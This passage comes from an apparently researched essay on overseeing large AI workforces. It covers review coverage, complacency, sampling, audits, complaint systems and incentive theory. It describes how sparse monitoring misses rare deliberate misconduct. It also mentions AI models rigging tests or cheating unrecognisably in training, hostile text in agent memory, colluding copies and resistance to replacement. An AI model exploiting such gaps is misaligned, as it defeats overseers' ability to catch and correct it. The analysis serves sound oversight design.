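Reviewers wrote roughly a quarter fewer comments per pull request, not half as many, while pull requests grew by about two thirds. In early 2024, an average reviewed pull request had about 370 lines and received about 1.4 comments. In June 2026, an average one without detected AI had about 600 lines and received 1.1. Some of the extra lines may be generated files that nobody needs to read closely. And if automatic tools now tidy up spacing and naming first, reviewers have less to comment on.

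*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) reported a far larger gap in another set of popular open-source projects. Among merged pull requests that people had made with the help of AI, 79% had no review or comment from anyone except the author and bots, compared with 19.8% of those that people made without AI in the same projects over the same months. Pull requests that AI agents submitted from their own accounts almost always got a human response.

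Newcomers to a project received the most reviews of any group when they worked without AI, as one would expect. Those who used AI received the fewest, and their merged changes went in after little more than four hours on average. Gao and colleagues suspect that people gave AI the easy jobs, but they did not compare the tasks. They also did not link different usernames belonging to the same person, so some of the newcomers may have been established developers.

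In June 2026, 29% of merged pull requests with detected AI involvement had no human review, according to Bodkin and colleagues. This is far below the other group's 79%, but the two groups chose different projects and identified AI involvement differently. The size of the gap between AI and human work will remain uncertain until someone applies one method to both sets of projects.

### Where review kept up

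Projects that joined the open-source sample during the study account for much of the fall in coverage. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter studied, the number of merged pull requests rose by about half between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Across all the groups that Bodkin and colleagues list, coverage in these repositories was about 76% at the start and 78% at the end. Even for very high-volume accounts, people reviewed a larger share of the work in these repositories than in the full sample, at 44% in June. Comments per thousand lines still fell by about half.

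Trellis, a software company with four developers, published figures on a similar increase. After the team started using AI coding tools in December 2025, it merged 277 pull requests a month, up from 178. Its reviewers asked for 0.84 changes per reviewed pull request, down from 0.89, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The reviewers were apparently as demanding as before, and their total comments rose by 19%.

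Trellis credits much of this to automating routine checks. It went through 1,317 changes that reviewers had requested over 13 months and judged that ordinary automatic rules could have handled 11% of them with certainty, and that an AI reviewer might have caught another 55%. The remaining third concerned matters such as new designs, the purpose of a change, and knowledge of the business, which the company still wants a person to review.

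However, the share of pull requests that people reviewed fell here too. Requested changes averaged over all pull requests, including those with no human review, went from 0.67 to 0.51. Together with the average for reviewed pull requests, this implies that people reviewed about 75% of pull requests before and about 61% after. Trellis says the unreviewed ones were low-stakes changes, such as those to documentation and internal tools. Skipping these may well be right, but review kept up only for the work the team still chose to review.

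Both of these increases were about 50%, whereas volume had tripled when He and colleagues saw coverage drop by 21 points. Reviewers may well keep up with a moderate rise in volume and fall behind after that, but three cases with different kinds of staff and software are too few to show where that happens. An organisation planning to run hundreds of AI workers per supervisor would be far outside the range of all three.

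### What reviewers say they do

Comments are an indirect sign of attention, so it also helps to ask reviewers directly. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and then surveyed 2,590. Since colleagues began writing code with AI, 56% had found it harder to keep up with reviews, while 22% had found it easier. Asked how often they did a less thorough review than they wanted, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often. In addition, 56% said code review left them more mentally drained than before, while 24% disagreed.

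Most of these questions went to only a few hundred respondents, and about nine in ten people invited to take the survey did not respond. A more hopeful finding is that about 71% said they had shifted their attention to higher-level matters such as a change's design and purpose. A reviewer who asks whether a feature should exist instead of correcting variable names will write fewer comments per line but may provide better oversight.

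The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. If the supervisors in the earlier example had ten hours a week, or two hours a day instead of six, their coverage would drop from 1.5% to 0.5%.

The developer who directs an AI agent is supposed to check its work before a colleague reviews the pull request. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise agents. The developers put a good deal of effort in before the agent started work. They wrote standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, and drew up plans with it. They also broke big jobs into small ones so the results would be easier to check.

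Once an agent was running, they rarely watched it. Most never looked at its reasoning unless something odd caught their eye, such as a task taking far too long. When the work was done, some read every line, especially if the code had to fit into a larger system. Many relied on substitutes for full review:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, even when the agent had written the tests.
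- They skimmed the changes for anything that looked out of place.
- In unfamiliar territory, they trusted the agent because they could not judge the work. One developer released a feature in a programming language that he or she had not known a month earlier.

These habits make sense for someone short of time, and good tests can find faults that a tired reader would miss. But developers who rely on them will predictably miss an agent that departs from its plan or writes a test too weak to catch faults. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers in July and August 2025, mostly at one company, and those developers were giving agents fairly small tasks. Not watching an agent is more worrying when it works alone for a day.

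### Why attention gets worse

Lack of time explains much of this, but giving supervisors more time per piece would not fully solve the problem. People also pay less attention when they repeatedly approve the same kind of thing, when a machine is usually right, or when faults are rare. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, argues that supervising AI agents causes the first two of these lapses.

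Approval fatigue sets in when an agent keeps asking for permission. Nearly every request is harmless, so the user gets into the habit of agreeing. Hospitals have long had a similar problem with computer systems that interrupt doctors with warnings and reminders. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that primary-care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one during a patient's visit. Acceptance also fell when reminders were repeated, but a heavy workload in itself had no clear effect. If the same holds for supervision of AI workers, cutting needless requests would help more than giving supervisors fewer cases.

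That study used hospital records and was not a controlled experiment. Hospital staff who are tired dismiss the warning, but a tired person supervising an AI agent lets it go ahead, which is more dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence about agents comes largely from users' own accounts. Approval fatigue could explain why silent approvals doubled in He and colleagues' data, but so could a shortage of time.

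Automation complacency is the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) demonstrated it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They were also supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught 82% of these when the system's reliability kept switching between high and low, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant.

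The effect disappeared when watching the gauges was the volunteers' only job. A supervisor who is running several AI agents, or who has other work to do, is in the same position as the volunteers with three tasks. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed glanced at agents only occasionally, which is consistent with the experiment. But interviews cannot measure how many failures they missed, and a developer who deliberately ignores a trustworthy agent's small tasks may be using time well.

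People also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They gave up searching sooner after many pictures without a tool.

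Later experiments showed that some of these misses were mistaken key presses, which volunteers corrected when they could change their last answer. But the effect also appears among professionals doing their ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added known cases of breast cancer to the normal caseload of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of them. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

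Neither He and colleagues nor Bodkin and colleagues could look for this effect in code review, because nobody knows how many faults their pull requests contained. Reading a contract or a program is also slower and more deliberate than scanning a picture, so the percentages may not carry over. If they did, better AI workers would still leave fewer mistakes behind in total. Out of 1,000 contracts, reviewers would miss 16 faulty ones if one in ten had a fault, and three if one in a hundred did. But some serious faults may not become rarer as the AI improves, such as a clause that an AI worker has inserted on purpose. As ordinary mistakes disappear, reviewers find fewer faults, search less carefully, and become more likely to approve a contract with such a clause.

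## Choosing which work to review

In the example of 10,000 AI workers and 100 supervisors, the company produces 120,000 pieces of work a day, and the supervisors can check about 1,800 of them at 20 minutes each. They could draw those 1,800 at random, pick the ones most likely to be wrong, prioritize actions that can't be undone, or wait for complaints. These methods find different faults, so the choice depends on which faults the company most needs to catch.

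### What a random sample can find

Suppose a share p of all the work is faulty, and a supervisor reviews n pieces at random. The chance that any one piece is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)^n. In every other case, the sample contains at least one faulty piece:

chance of at least one fault in the sample = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of the work is faulty, 90 reviews have a 99% chance of including a fault. These reviews take 30 hours in total, so five of the supervisors could finish them in a day. The formula doesn't include the total amount of work, so the chance is about the same for ten million contracts as for ten thousand. Reviewing only 1.5% of the work is therefore less alarming than it sounds when faults are common.

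Random sampling is a good way to measure common faults, but it does not prevent rare disasters. Suppose that ten pieces of work in a million are disastrous, such as a payment of the company's reserves to a fraudster. A 1% sample means 10,000 reviews, which would occupy all 100 supervisors for five and a half days, and it has only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten. Even if it includes one, the other nine probably go through. For a 95% chance of including at least one, supervisors would have to review 26% of the work. For a 95% chance of including all ten, they would have to review 99.5%.

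A sample with no faults is also easy to over-interpret. As a rule of thumb, if n random reviews find no faults, the true fault rate is probably below 3/n, because at any higher rate the sample would have contained a fault at least 95% of the time. Ninety clean reviews therefore suggest a rate below about 3.3%, which still allows for 4,000 faulty pieces of work a day out of 120,000.

The 90 reviews also cover only one kind of work. A company that wanted a separate answer for each of 20 kinds would need 1,800 reviews, which is all it can do in a day, so it would probably spread them over a few weeks.

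All of this assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they miss 30% of faults, as radiologists missed 30% of cancers when cancers were rare, a true fault rate of 5% would look like 3.5%. Ninety reviews would still almost certainly find at least one fault, but the company would underestimate the fault rate.

### Risk and irreversibility

Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that a supervisor with hundreds of agents mainly has to decide where to direct attention. The obvious choice is the work that looks most dangerous. A company might score each piece of work by the money involved, how unusual the request was, and how often similar work has gone wrong. Suppose a million pieces of work include ten disasters, eight of them in the highest-scoring 1%. Reviewing those 10,000 pieces would cover all eight, while a random sample of the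 same size would include a disaster only about one time in ten.

But a score depends on what people already believe is dangerous. The other two disasters may be unforeseen kinds in work that looks routine, and supervisors who review only the top 1% would never open that work. The problem can also reinforce itself. Reviewers find faults where they look, the company uses those faults to improve the score, and reviewers then follow the new score back to the same places.

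A company can also require a person's approval before an AI worker does anything irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a database. Unlike a review of finished work, this can prevent the harm. Foster proposes that agents' interfaces should mark which actions can be undone, and that agents should need a stronger justification for the others.

An instruction to ask for approval first works only if the AI worker follows it. Foster recommends enforcing important limits outside the agent, in a small mechanism that people can verify, because nobody can check every plan an agent might make. If the bank refuses any transfer above $100,000 without a supervisor's signature, the limit holds even when the AI worker misunderstands its instructions.

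The list of such actions has to be short. If 1% of the company's 120,000 daily pieces of work needed approval, and each approval took as long as an ordinary review, approvals would take 400 of the supervisors' 600 hours. At 2%, the supervisors could not keep up. A long list would also bring back approval fatigue, and supervisors might approve a damaging deletion without checking it properly.

A list will leave out many decisions, and for these the AI worker may have to judge for itself whether to ask. Foster points out that this means weighing the downside of interrupting someone against the risk of going ahead. An AI worker that has misread the situation may see no reason to interrupt anyone.

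| Method | What it finds best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Common faults, including kinds nobody expected | Most rare faults |
| Selection by risk | Serious faults of a known kind | New kinds of fault, and faults in work that looks safe |
| Approval of irreversible actions | Single drastic acts, before they happen | Harm from many small steps, and acts that nobody realised were irreversible |

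Because each method misses different things, a company has good reason to combine them. It could spend most of its review time on risky work and approvals and still reserve 5%, or 30 hours a day, for a random sample.

### How a tax agency chooses

For decades, tax agencies have reviewed only a very small share of returns. IRS data show that the US tax agency audited 0.3% of the 161 million individual returns for 2021, the latest tax year for which the usual time limit on audits has passed. The rate was 0.2% for incomes between $50,000 and $500,000, 6.6% for incomes of $10 million or more, and 35.9% for corporations with at least $20 billion in assets.

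The IRS picks returns for audit through methods that include computer screening and random sampling, according to its *Compliance presence*. Separately, its computers compare what taxpayers report with what employers, banks and others have reported about them. In fiscal 2025, the agency closed about 987,000 cases that arose from mismatches between these reports, twice the number of audits.

Only 13% of the completed audits of individual tax returns for 2021 led to no change, but for people with incomes of $10 million or more, the figure was 43%. The audit results alone don't show whether the very rich fill in their returns more accurately or whether their returns are so complicated that examiners cannot find the errors.

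They also reveal little about the other 99.7% of returns, because the IRS chose most of the audited ones for looking suspicious. It runs a separate programme of random audits to learn about taxpayers in general. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report from the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results for 2014 and 2015, when the programme covered roughly one return in 10,000. Among people who reported income from a business they owned alone, 65% had understated it, by an average of about $13,500. Another 28% had got it right, and the rest had overstated it. Even a tiny sample gives a clear picture of understatement because it is so common.

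Random audits also expose weaknesses in the information behind risk scores. Of the 1.9 million taxpayers who reported a loss or no income, 37% belonged in a higher income bracket, some in a much higher one. A rule that picks returns by reported income therefore relies on the number that an audit is supposed to check. A company would make the same mistake if it scored the risk of AI workers' output from their own descriptions of it.

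Independent records can help supervisors choose which work to review. Taxpayers misreport about 1% of income when others report most of it to the IRS, but about 55% when others report little or none. Some of that gap may come from other differences between wages and business profits, and people are more honest when they know the agency already has the figure. Still, a company could check all of its AI work against independent records with little human effort. When AI workers record deliveries, for example, a computer can compare their entries with the warehouse's own counts and send only the mismatches to a supervisor.

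Even a careful audit misses a lot. The IRS compares the results of different examiners and estimates what the best of them would have found in every case. This adjustment raises its estimate of the tax that individuals fail to report from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. GAO notes that the adjustment could be too high or too low. For example, it leaves out anything that all the examiners miss. In a trial on returns reporting more than $30 million of income, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally picked out different issues from the examiners who normally do the random audits.

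A company can easily estimate how many faults its supervisors miss by giving the same AI work to two of them. The IRS can't test its estimate this way because it can't audit the same taxpayer twice. Suppose each supervisor finds 40 faults, and 20 of these are the same. Each has found half of the faults the other found, which suggests that each finds about half of all the faults. That would mean there are about 80 in total and both supervisors missed about 20. The true total could be higher if some faults are hard for anyone to spot.

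Random audits are tempting to cut because many of them examine people who have done nothing wrong. The IRS audited a random sample of 45,000 returns for 2001, about 14,000 for 2015, and only about 4,000 a year for most years since. GAO reports that the agency attributed the cut to declining resources. Ordinary audits have since become scarcer too, with new audits of individuals falling by 30% in fiscal 2025 after heavy staff losses, according to CFO Brew. When the IRS projected unpaid tax for 2021, it assumed that people were still complying as they had in 2014–2016. A company that replaces its AI workers with a new model every few months would need much more recent audit results.

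The IRS's newer design splits the smaller sample in two. The agency draws 1,500 returns at random from groups that together cover all taxpayers, and it sets up the groups to include more cases of a kind it has not seen recently. It picks another 2,500 returns whose filers seem likely to owe much more tax. The random part helps the IRS update the models that choose returns for ordinary audits, which could otherwise keep selecting returns based on outdated patterns of evasion. GAO found that the IRS had adopted this design before fully evaluating it, so its success is still uncertain.

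### Waiting for complaints

Supervisors can also rely on the people affected by the work to report problems. The political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz used this idea in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) to answer critics who said Congress neglected its duty to oversee government agencies. They distinguished "police patrols", in which legislators inspect a sample of what agencies do, from "fire alarms", in which legislators set up procedures for citizens and interest groups to complain, and act on those complaints.

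McCubbins and Schwartz argued that it is sensible for legislators to prefer alarms. Other people do most of the work of watching the agencies, and legislators spend less time on agencies that are doing nothing wrong. Laws are also often vague, so legislators may not know what they object to until somebody complains. Similarly, a company that tells its AI workers to "treat customers fairly" may not know what it considers unfair until a customer complains.

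For an alarm to work, somebody has to suffer harm, notice it, and have a way to make a believable complaint. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, focus on whether the complaint is believable. Anyone who knows more than the legislator can lie, so the legislator needs some idea of whether that person also has a motive to. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, reach a similar conclusion about election campaigns. A challenger has a strong incentive to search for an incumbent's mistakes, but voters benefit only if they can verify the accusations with almost no effort.

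Some AI work meets these conditions better than most government work does. If an AI worker wrongly refuses a refund, the customer will notice immediately and know whom to call. The supervisor can open the log, which may contain every step of the decision, and see within minutes whether the customer is right.

But customers who receive refunds they don't deserve rarely report it. Cameron and Gordon describe this bias using earlier work by the economist Canice Prendergast, and compare it to the way students complain about unexpectedly low grades but never about unexpectedly high ones. A shop that retrained its AI workers only in response to complaints would gradually teach them to give everyone a refund.

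Complaints can also distort work in other ways. Prendergast (2001), in *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, found evidence that Los Angeles police officers responded to increased oversight by doing less crime-fighting, apparently to avoid investigations. An AI worker has no career to protect, but training that penalises every complaint could similarly make it reluctant to do anything that might upset someone. Cameron and Gordon also discuss the danger that a boss will learn to ignore people who raise the alarm too often. This could become a serious problem if customers use AI to write complaints, since they could then send thousands with almost no effort or expense.

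Other AI work fails the conditions at the start, because the harm takes years to appear. If an AI worker leaves the liability limit out of a supply contract, the other party may benefit and have no reason to mention it. The company may not notice until a delivery goes badly wrong. Reid and colleagues point out that software errors tend to surface quickly, whereas legal work needs a qualified person to assess it, and long-range plans have no right answer to compare them with. Alarms are therefore likely to work best in software, the field that has adopted AI agents fastest, and success there may make people too hopeful about other fields.

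Delay in finding a fault does more harm when the AI workforce is large. If one piece of work in 10,000 has a certain fault, the company in the example produces 12 faulty pieces a day. If six months pass before anybody complains, it will have produced about 2,200.

Sometimes no particular person is harmed. An AI worker might misreport an experiment that nobody repeats, or overcharge a million customers by a cent each. Tax evasion is similar because the cost of one false return is spread over the whole country. Few people can notice it, let alone complain, so the IRS has to look for it itself.

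A company can create some of the missing conditions. It could send customers a plain explanation of each charge, or give one employee the job of objecting on behalf of people who will never see the work. It could also ask its AI workers to report problems. Lupia and McCubbins count reports from the officials themselves as a kind of fire alarm, but these also depend on the reporter's motives. An honest AI worker may be the first to notice a fault in a colleague's contract, but if the copies were colluding, a lack of reports would not be evidence that the work was sound.

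### What one copy reveals about the rest

The formula treats all work as if it came from one source, which hides differences between human workers. A sample of 90 contracts from an office of 10,000 people can show that the office as a whole has a problem, but supervisors would learn almost nothing about the 9,910 or more people whose work wasn't checked. To have a 99% chance of catching each person who gets 5% of contracts wrong, supervisors would have to review 90 contracts per person, or 900,000 in total, which would take the 100 supervisors 500 days.

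If the 10,000 workers are copies of one AI system with the same instructions, they share the same flaws, so supervisors are in effect assessing one worker, and 90 reviews may be enough. When a review finds a mistake, supervisors can also give the same contract to a hundred fresh copies and see how many repeat it, which no office could do with human staff. Low coverage is therefore much less worrying for faults that turn up regularly.

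It offers far less help with faults that appear only in rare circumstances. Suppose an AI worker drafts contracts well unless the supplier is in a country with an unusual rule about late payment, which happens once in 100,000 contracts. Every copy has the flaw, but it affects almost none of their contracts. Here p is how often the circumstance arises, and running identical copies doesn't raise it. By the rule of thumb, supervisors would need to review 300,000 contracts without finding a fault to be reasonably sure that the fault rate was below one in 100,000. That would take the company's 100 supervisors 167 days of doing nothing else.

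Rare circumstances can also suddenly become common. If a large country adopted the same rule about late payment, thousands of copies would start making the same mistake at once. Their good record from the month before would be accurate but no longer relevant, because they earned it under different conditions.

Copies may not stay identical. They can have different instructions and tools, and those that keep a memory build up different histories. Foster warns that hostile text in an agent's memory can change its behaviour long after the agent read it. One copy might read such a message in a supplier's email in March and act on it in June, while the other 9,999 are unaffected. An update to the underlying model also means that earlier reviews describe a system the company no longer runs.

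Deliberate wrongdoing would be even harder to find by sampling. If supervisors choose the sample after the work is finished, an AI worker cannot know which pieces they will review. But it could misbehave so rarely that the sample would probably miss it, just as it would probably miss the ten disasters in a million.

Supervisors can improve their chances by searching for unusual cases instead of relying on random draws, much as the IRS does with part of its sample. In the example, the unusual payment rule comes up only about once a day among 120,000 pieces of work. If the company grouped contracts by the supplier's country and reviewed a few from each group, it could find the flaw within days. It could also write test contracts for every country before deploying the AI workers. Both approaches depend on somebody suspecting that the country matters. If the flaw depended on the length of the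 supplier's name, or on two clauses that seldom appear together, the same reviews could easily miss it.

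## Deciding whether rewards and penalties can replace inspection

If inspection is unlikely to find rare, deliberate wrongdoing, an employer can try to make it not worth attempting. Employers have always relied on this to some extent, because they can't check everything their staff do. Principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies delegation, describes how employers use pay, penalties and the threat of dismissal to get good work from people whose aims differ from theirs. With AI workers, these tools would have to work on software that has no bank account or living expenses.

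### How large a penalty has to be

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from anything else they could do with their time. Suppose an offence brings a gain g, the chance of detection is p, and the penalty is f. To somebody who cares only about the average result, the offence is worth:

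g − p × f

The penalty deters this person if p × f is larger than g, so f has to be larger than g / p. At a review coverage of 1.5%, that is about 67 times the gain. An employee who could gain $1,000 by inventing an invoice would need to face a penalty of more than $66,667. If reviewers also miss 30% of the faults in the work they review, the chance of detection drops to 1.05% and the penalty has to exceed about 95 times the gain.

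Becker then looks for the lowest total loss to society, adding the harm from offences to the expense of catching and punishing offenders. If offenders care only about the average outcome, halving the chance of detection and doubling the penalty deters them just as well and saves money on police. Taken to its limit, this argument leads to very little inspection and ruinous penalties, which would suit a company with 100 supervisors and 10,000 AI workers.

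Real offenders seem to be deterred more by certain detection than by severe punishment. Becker cites this as a common view among judges, and estimates from American state data on seven serious crimes usually agreed. In the model, this means offenders like taking risks, so a rare, heavy penalty deters them less than a frequent, light one, even when the average penalty is the same. People also cannot pay fines larger than what they have.

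An AI worker has no money to lose, but its developer can penalise it during training. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at a task and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They could review 1.5% of the attempts and, wherever they found cheating, subtract more than 67 times the points the cheating had earned. This penalty takes no resources to impose, and the model cannot go bankrupt. This training also works on average scores, so it fits Becker's simplest case better than most criminals do.

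A 67-fold penalty for detected cheating may not make up for checking only 1.5% of a model's attempts. If the model cheats 100 times during training, there is a 22% chance that reviewers catch none of it and training rewards it every time. Developers often scale down extreme scores to keep training stable, which would weaken the penalty. The penalty also applies only to cheating that reviewers recognise, so the model might learn to cheat in ways they don't recognise.

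A fine gives a worker a reason to behave, but a penalty in training works by making the AI somewhat different, and it is over once training ends. A deployed copy usually doesn't learn from a bad review, and it may have stopped running before anybody checks its work.

### A job worth keeping

Few employers could fine their staff 67 times the gain from misconduct, but they can dismiss them. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, worked out when that threat is enough. If people who lose their jobs can walk into identical ones the next day, dismissal costs them nothing and everybody slacks. A firm therefore has to offer a job that is worth keeping. The lowest wage that keeps people working is:

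wage = benefit + effort + effort × (a + b + r) / q

"Benefit" is what an unemployed person receives, and "effort" is the trouble of working properly, expressed in money. The firm catches slackers at rate q, and unemployed people find work at rate a. Workers also leave for unrelated reasons at rate b, and r is the interest rate they use to compare future income with present income.

Suppose a worker would receive $20,000 a year in benefit and counts the effort of working as a loss of $10,000 a year. The worker would leave for unrelated reasons about once every ten years and discounts the future by 5% a year.

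| How often the firm catches a slacker | Average time to find a new job | Lowest wage that prevents slacking |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | One year | $41,500 |
| Once in four years | One year | $76,000 |
| Once a year | One month | $151,500 |

Higher pay can replace inspection, but the extra pay needed quadruples when the firm catches slackers a quarter as often. If every firm raises its wages, they all hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal a penalty.

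Shutting down a copy is the obvious way to dismiss an AI worker, but a company that then starts another copy with the same instructions has rehired the same worker. The threat of shutdown also won't deter a copy that doesn't want to continue. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes to change this for personal AI agents that work for the same user over weeks, by making tenure, memory and reputation part of the agent's contract. Designers could also influence how much the agent weighs the future by deciding whether it continues as the same agent. The proposal counts a contract as an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can respond to it, and includes a way to measure that response.

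Most AI workers can expect much less future work. Suppose a copy lasts for one piece of work on average and has a 1.5% chance of review. Measured per piece, b is 1 and q is 0.015, so even with no chance of being restarted, the copy would need extra pay worth 67 times its effort. This matches the figure from Becker's calculation because such a copy has almost no future income to lose.

Withdrawing the whole model is a stronger threat. If its copies take the same shortcut 300 times in total, checking a 1.5% sample gives a 99% chance of catching at least one case. A penalty on all the copies together would then need to be only slightly larger than their total gain. But the threat of withdrawal would deter only copies that care whether their model stays in use, and training them to care would also give them a reason to hide faults and resist replacement. Developers also replace models every few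 months however well they behave, which has the same effect as a high b.

Promises of future rewards are no easier to use, because the employer can break them. Shapiro and Stiglitz considered having workers put down a deposit that they would forfeit for slacking, but pointed out that the employer could keep the money by falsely accusing them. Concern for its reputation only partly deters the employer, because new recruits often don't know how it treated earlier workers. A company could likewise break a promise to give an AI worker more computing time, and a fresh copy of the AI would have no memory of it.

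### When the whole team gets the credit

Dismissal also requires the employer to know who did the bad work. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied groups where this is hard to tell. For example, if ten partners split their earnings equally, a partner whose extra hour of work brings in $100 receives only $10 of it. Each partner would gladly work the extra hour for $60, but nobody does it for $10.

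Changing the shares does not solve this. Holmstrom proved that if a team sees only its total output and always pays out exactly what it earns, no way of dividing the money makes everybody work as hard as would be best for the group. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the proof. At the best level of effort, a worker who slacks enough to lower the team's earnings by $100 avoids effort worth about $100 to them. Nobody knows who slacked, so deterring this would mean cutting each of the ten workers' pay by about $100. That is $1,000 in lost pay, but the team has only $100 less to share out.

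An outside owner can avoid this problem by keeping some of the money. Suppose each of ten workers can produce $100 at a personal cost of $60. The owner pays each worker $80 if the total reaches $1,000, and nothing if it falls short. Anyone who slacks saves $60 but loses $80. Rasmusen (1987) points out in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that this doesn't always work if the workers dislike risk. For a team with no such owner, Rasmusen proposes a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when the result is poor.

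The obstacle that Holmstrom found largely disappears in training because scores, unlike money, do not have to add up to a fixed total. A developer can give each of ten copies full credit for the whole team's result. If the copies all run on one model, training one changes the others in the same way.

Group size is a bigger difficulty. In a group of 10,000 copies, one copy's laziness hardly changes the result, so the group's score contains very little information about it. Logs could record which copy did what, but somebody would have to read them. It is also uncertain whether copies will help each other when helping takes effort. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tests this by having AI agents decide whether to spend effort on information that mainly benefits a teammate.

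Withdrawing a model after a bad result is harsher than Rasmusen's massacre, because it removes every copy, including those that did nothing wrong. The company might still be right to do it, because the copies share their flaws. In that case, the withdrawal works by removing a faulty product, whether or not the threat of it influenced any copy.

### Rewarding what is easy to measure

A score can reward only what somebody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, examined what happens when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. The worker divides his or her attention to maximise:

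pay for measured results − personal cost of effort

The employer also benefits from unmeasured work, but the worker does not weigh that benefit when deciding where to put effort. If effort on one part of the job makes effort on the others more tiring, higher pay for the measured part leads the worker to put less effort into the rest.

Say a firm pays a drafter $10 for each contract. Drafting one takes an hour, and checking it for omissions takes another half an hour. In six hours, the drafter can earn $40 with four checked contracts or $60 with six unchecked ones. Doubling the rate to $20 makes this worse, because skipping the checks then earns the drafter an extra $40 instead of $20.

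Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that it can be best to pay a fixed wage and ignore measured output, even when the measurements are good and workers respond strongly to incentives. Their main example is the debate over paying teachers based on students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover. In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina went further and gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve the teacher's own performance rating.

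The score used to train AI workers takes the place of piece-rate pay. Rewarding a model whenever its code passes the tests encourages it to write good code, but encourages it just as strongly to rig the tests. Increasing the reward for passing does not favour the honest method.

An equivalent of the fixed wage is harder to find for AI models. Salaried people usually still do a reasonable amount of work, out of habit, pride or interest, but reinforcement learning that gives every attempt the same score teaches a model nothing. Developers could instead train the model on examples of careful work, though it would then copy any faults in the examples.

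Two other remedies in the paper apply more easily to AI workers. One is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A company could score some AI workers on how many contracts they draft, and have others look for omissions with no speed target. The other is to restrict what people can do besides their main job, especially when their performance is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a salesperson on commission can have more freedom during working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission gives the salesperson a reason to keep selling. By the same logic, an AI worker that writes long-range plans should have fewer tools and permissions than one whose output a computer can check. Such restrictions limit an AI worker whether or not it responds to rewards.

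### Mistakes that penalties cannot correct

Incentives can prevent a fault only if the worker can avoid it and has some reason not to avoid it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe a different kind of failure. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for a month with instructions to make a profit, but the machine lost money. Although Claude found suppliers for the drinks that employees wanted, it also sold novelty metal cubes at a loss, gave steep discounts to people who asked, and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

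Claude already had the goal of making a profit, so a fine would have given it no new information. Months later, Anthropic tried again with improved models and better oversight tools, and results in its own offices were much better. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Employees had learned how to exploit it, and it needed better judgement or a rule against selling below cost.

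Carelessness lies somewhere between dishonesty and inability. Fear of a penalty can persuade human staff to take more care, and they then make fewer honest mistakes. For an AI worker, taking more care mostly means using more computation, perhaps to reread the contract or compare it with the template. A company can buy that computation or require it in the instructions without threatening a penalty.

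To find out whether a model can avoid a fault, a company could give the same task to 100 copies and tell half of them that a supervisor will check every line. If the fault is much rarer in that half, the copies were able to avoid it, and incentives or instructions might help. If it is just as common, the company needs a better model, better information or a firmer limit on what the model can do.

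### Who can feel a penalty

Legal scholars disagree about whether penalties can influence AI agents. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that financial rewards might not change how an agent pursues its goals, that monitoring might fail at the speed and scale at which agents work, and that it is unclear how to impose a fine or social disapproval on an agent. *How to Count AIs* counters that training already teaches a model to respond to incentives, and that liability or the seizure of assets will influence any competent agent if it learns of the threat and the threat affects its goals.

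The second view has some experimental support. *How to Count AIs* comes with a simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which language models played both employers and workers. The models preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust, and behaved more as economists would predict when they deliberated for longer. But a model in such a game has a payoff to maximise, whereas a copy drafting supply contracts may have no goal except to finish the draft. In that case, the only penalties that affect it are ones that get in the way of finishing, such as losing access to a tool or having the work sent back.

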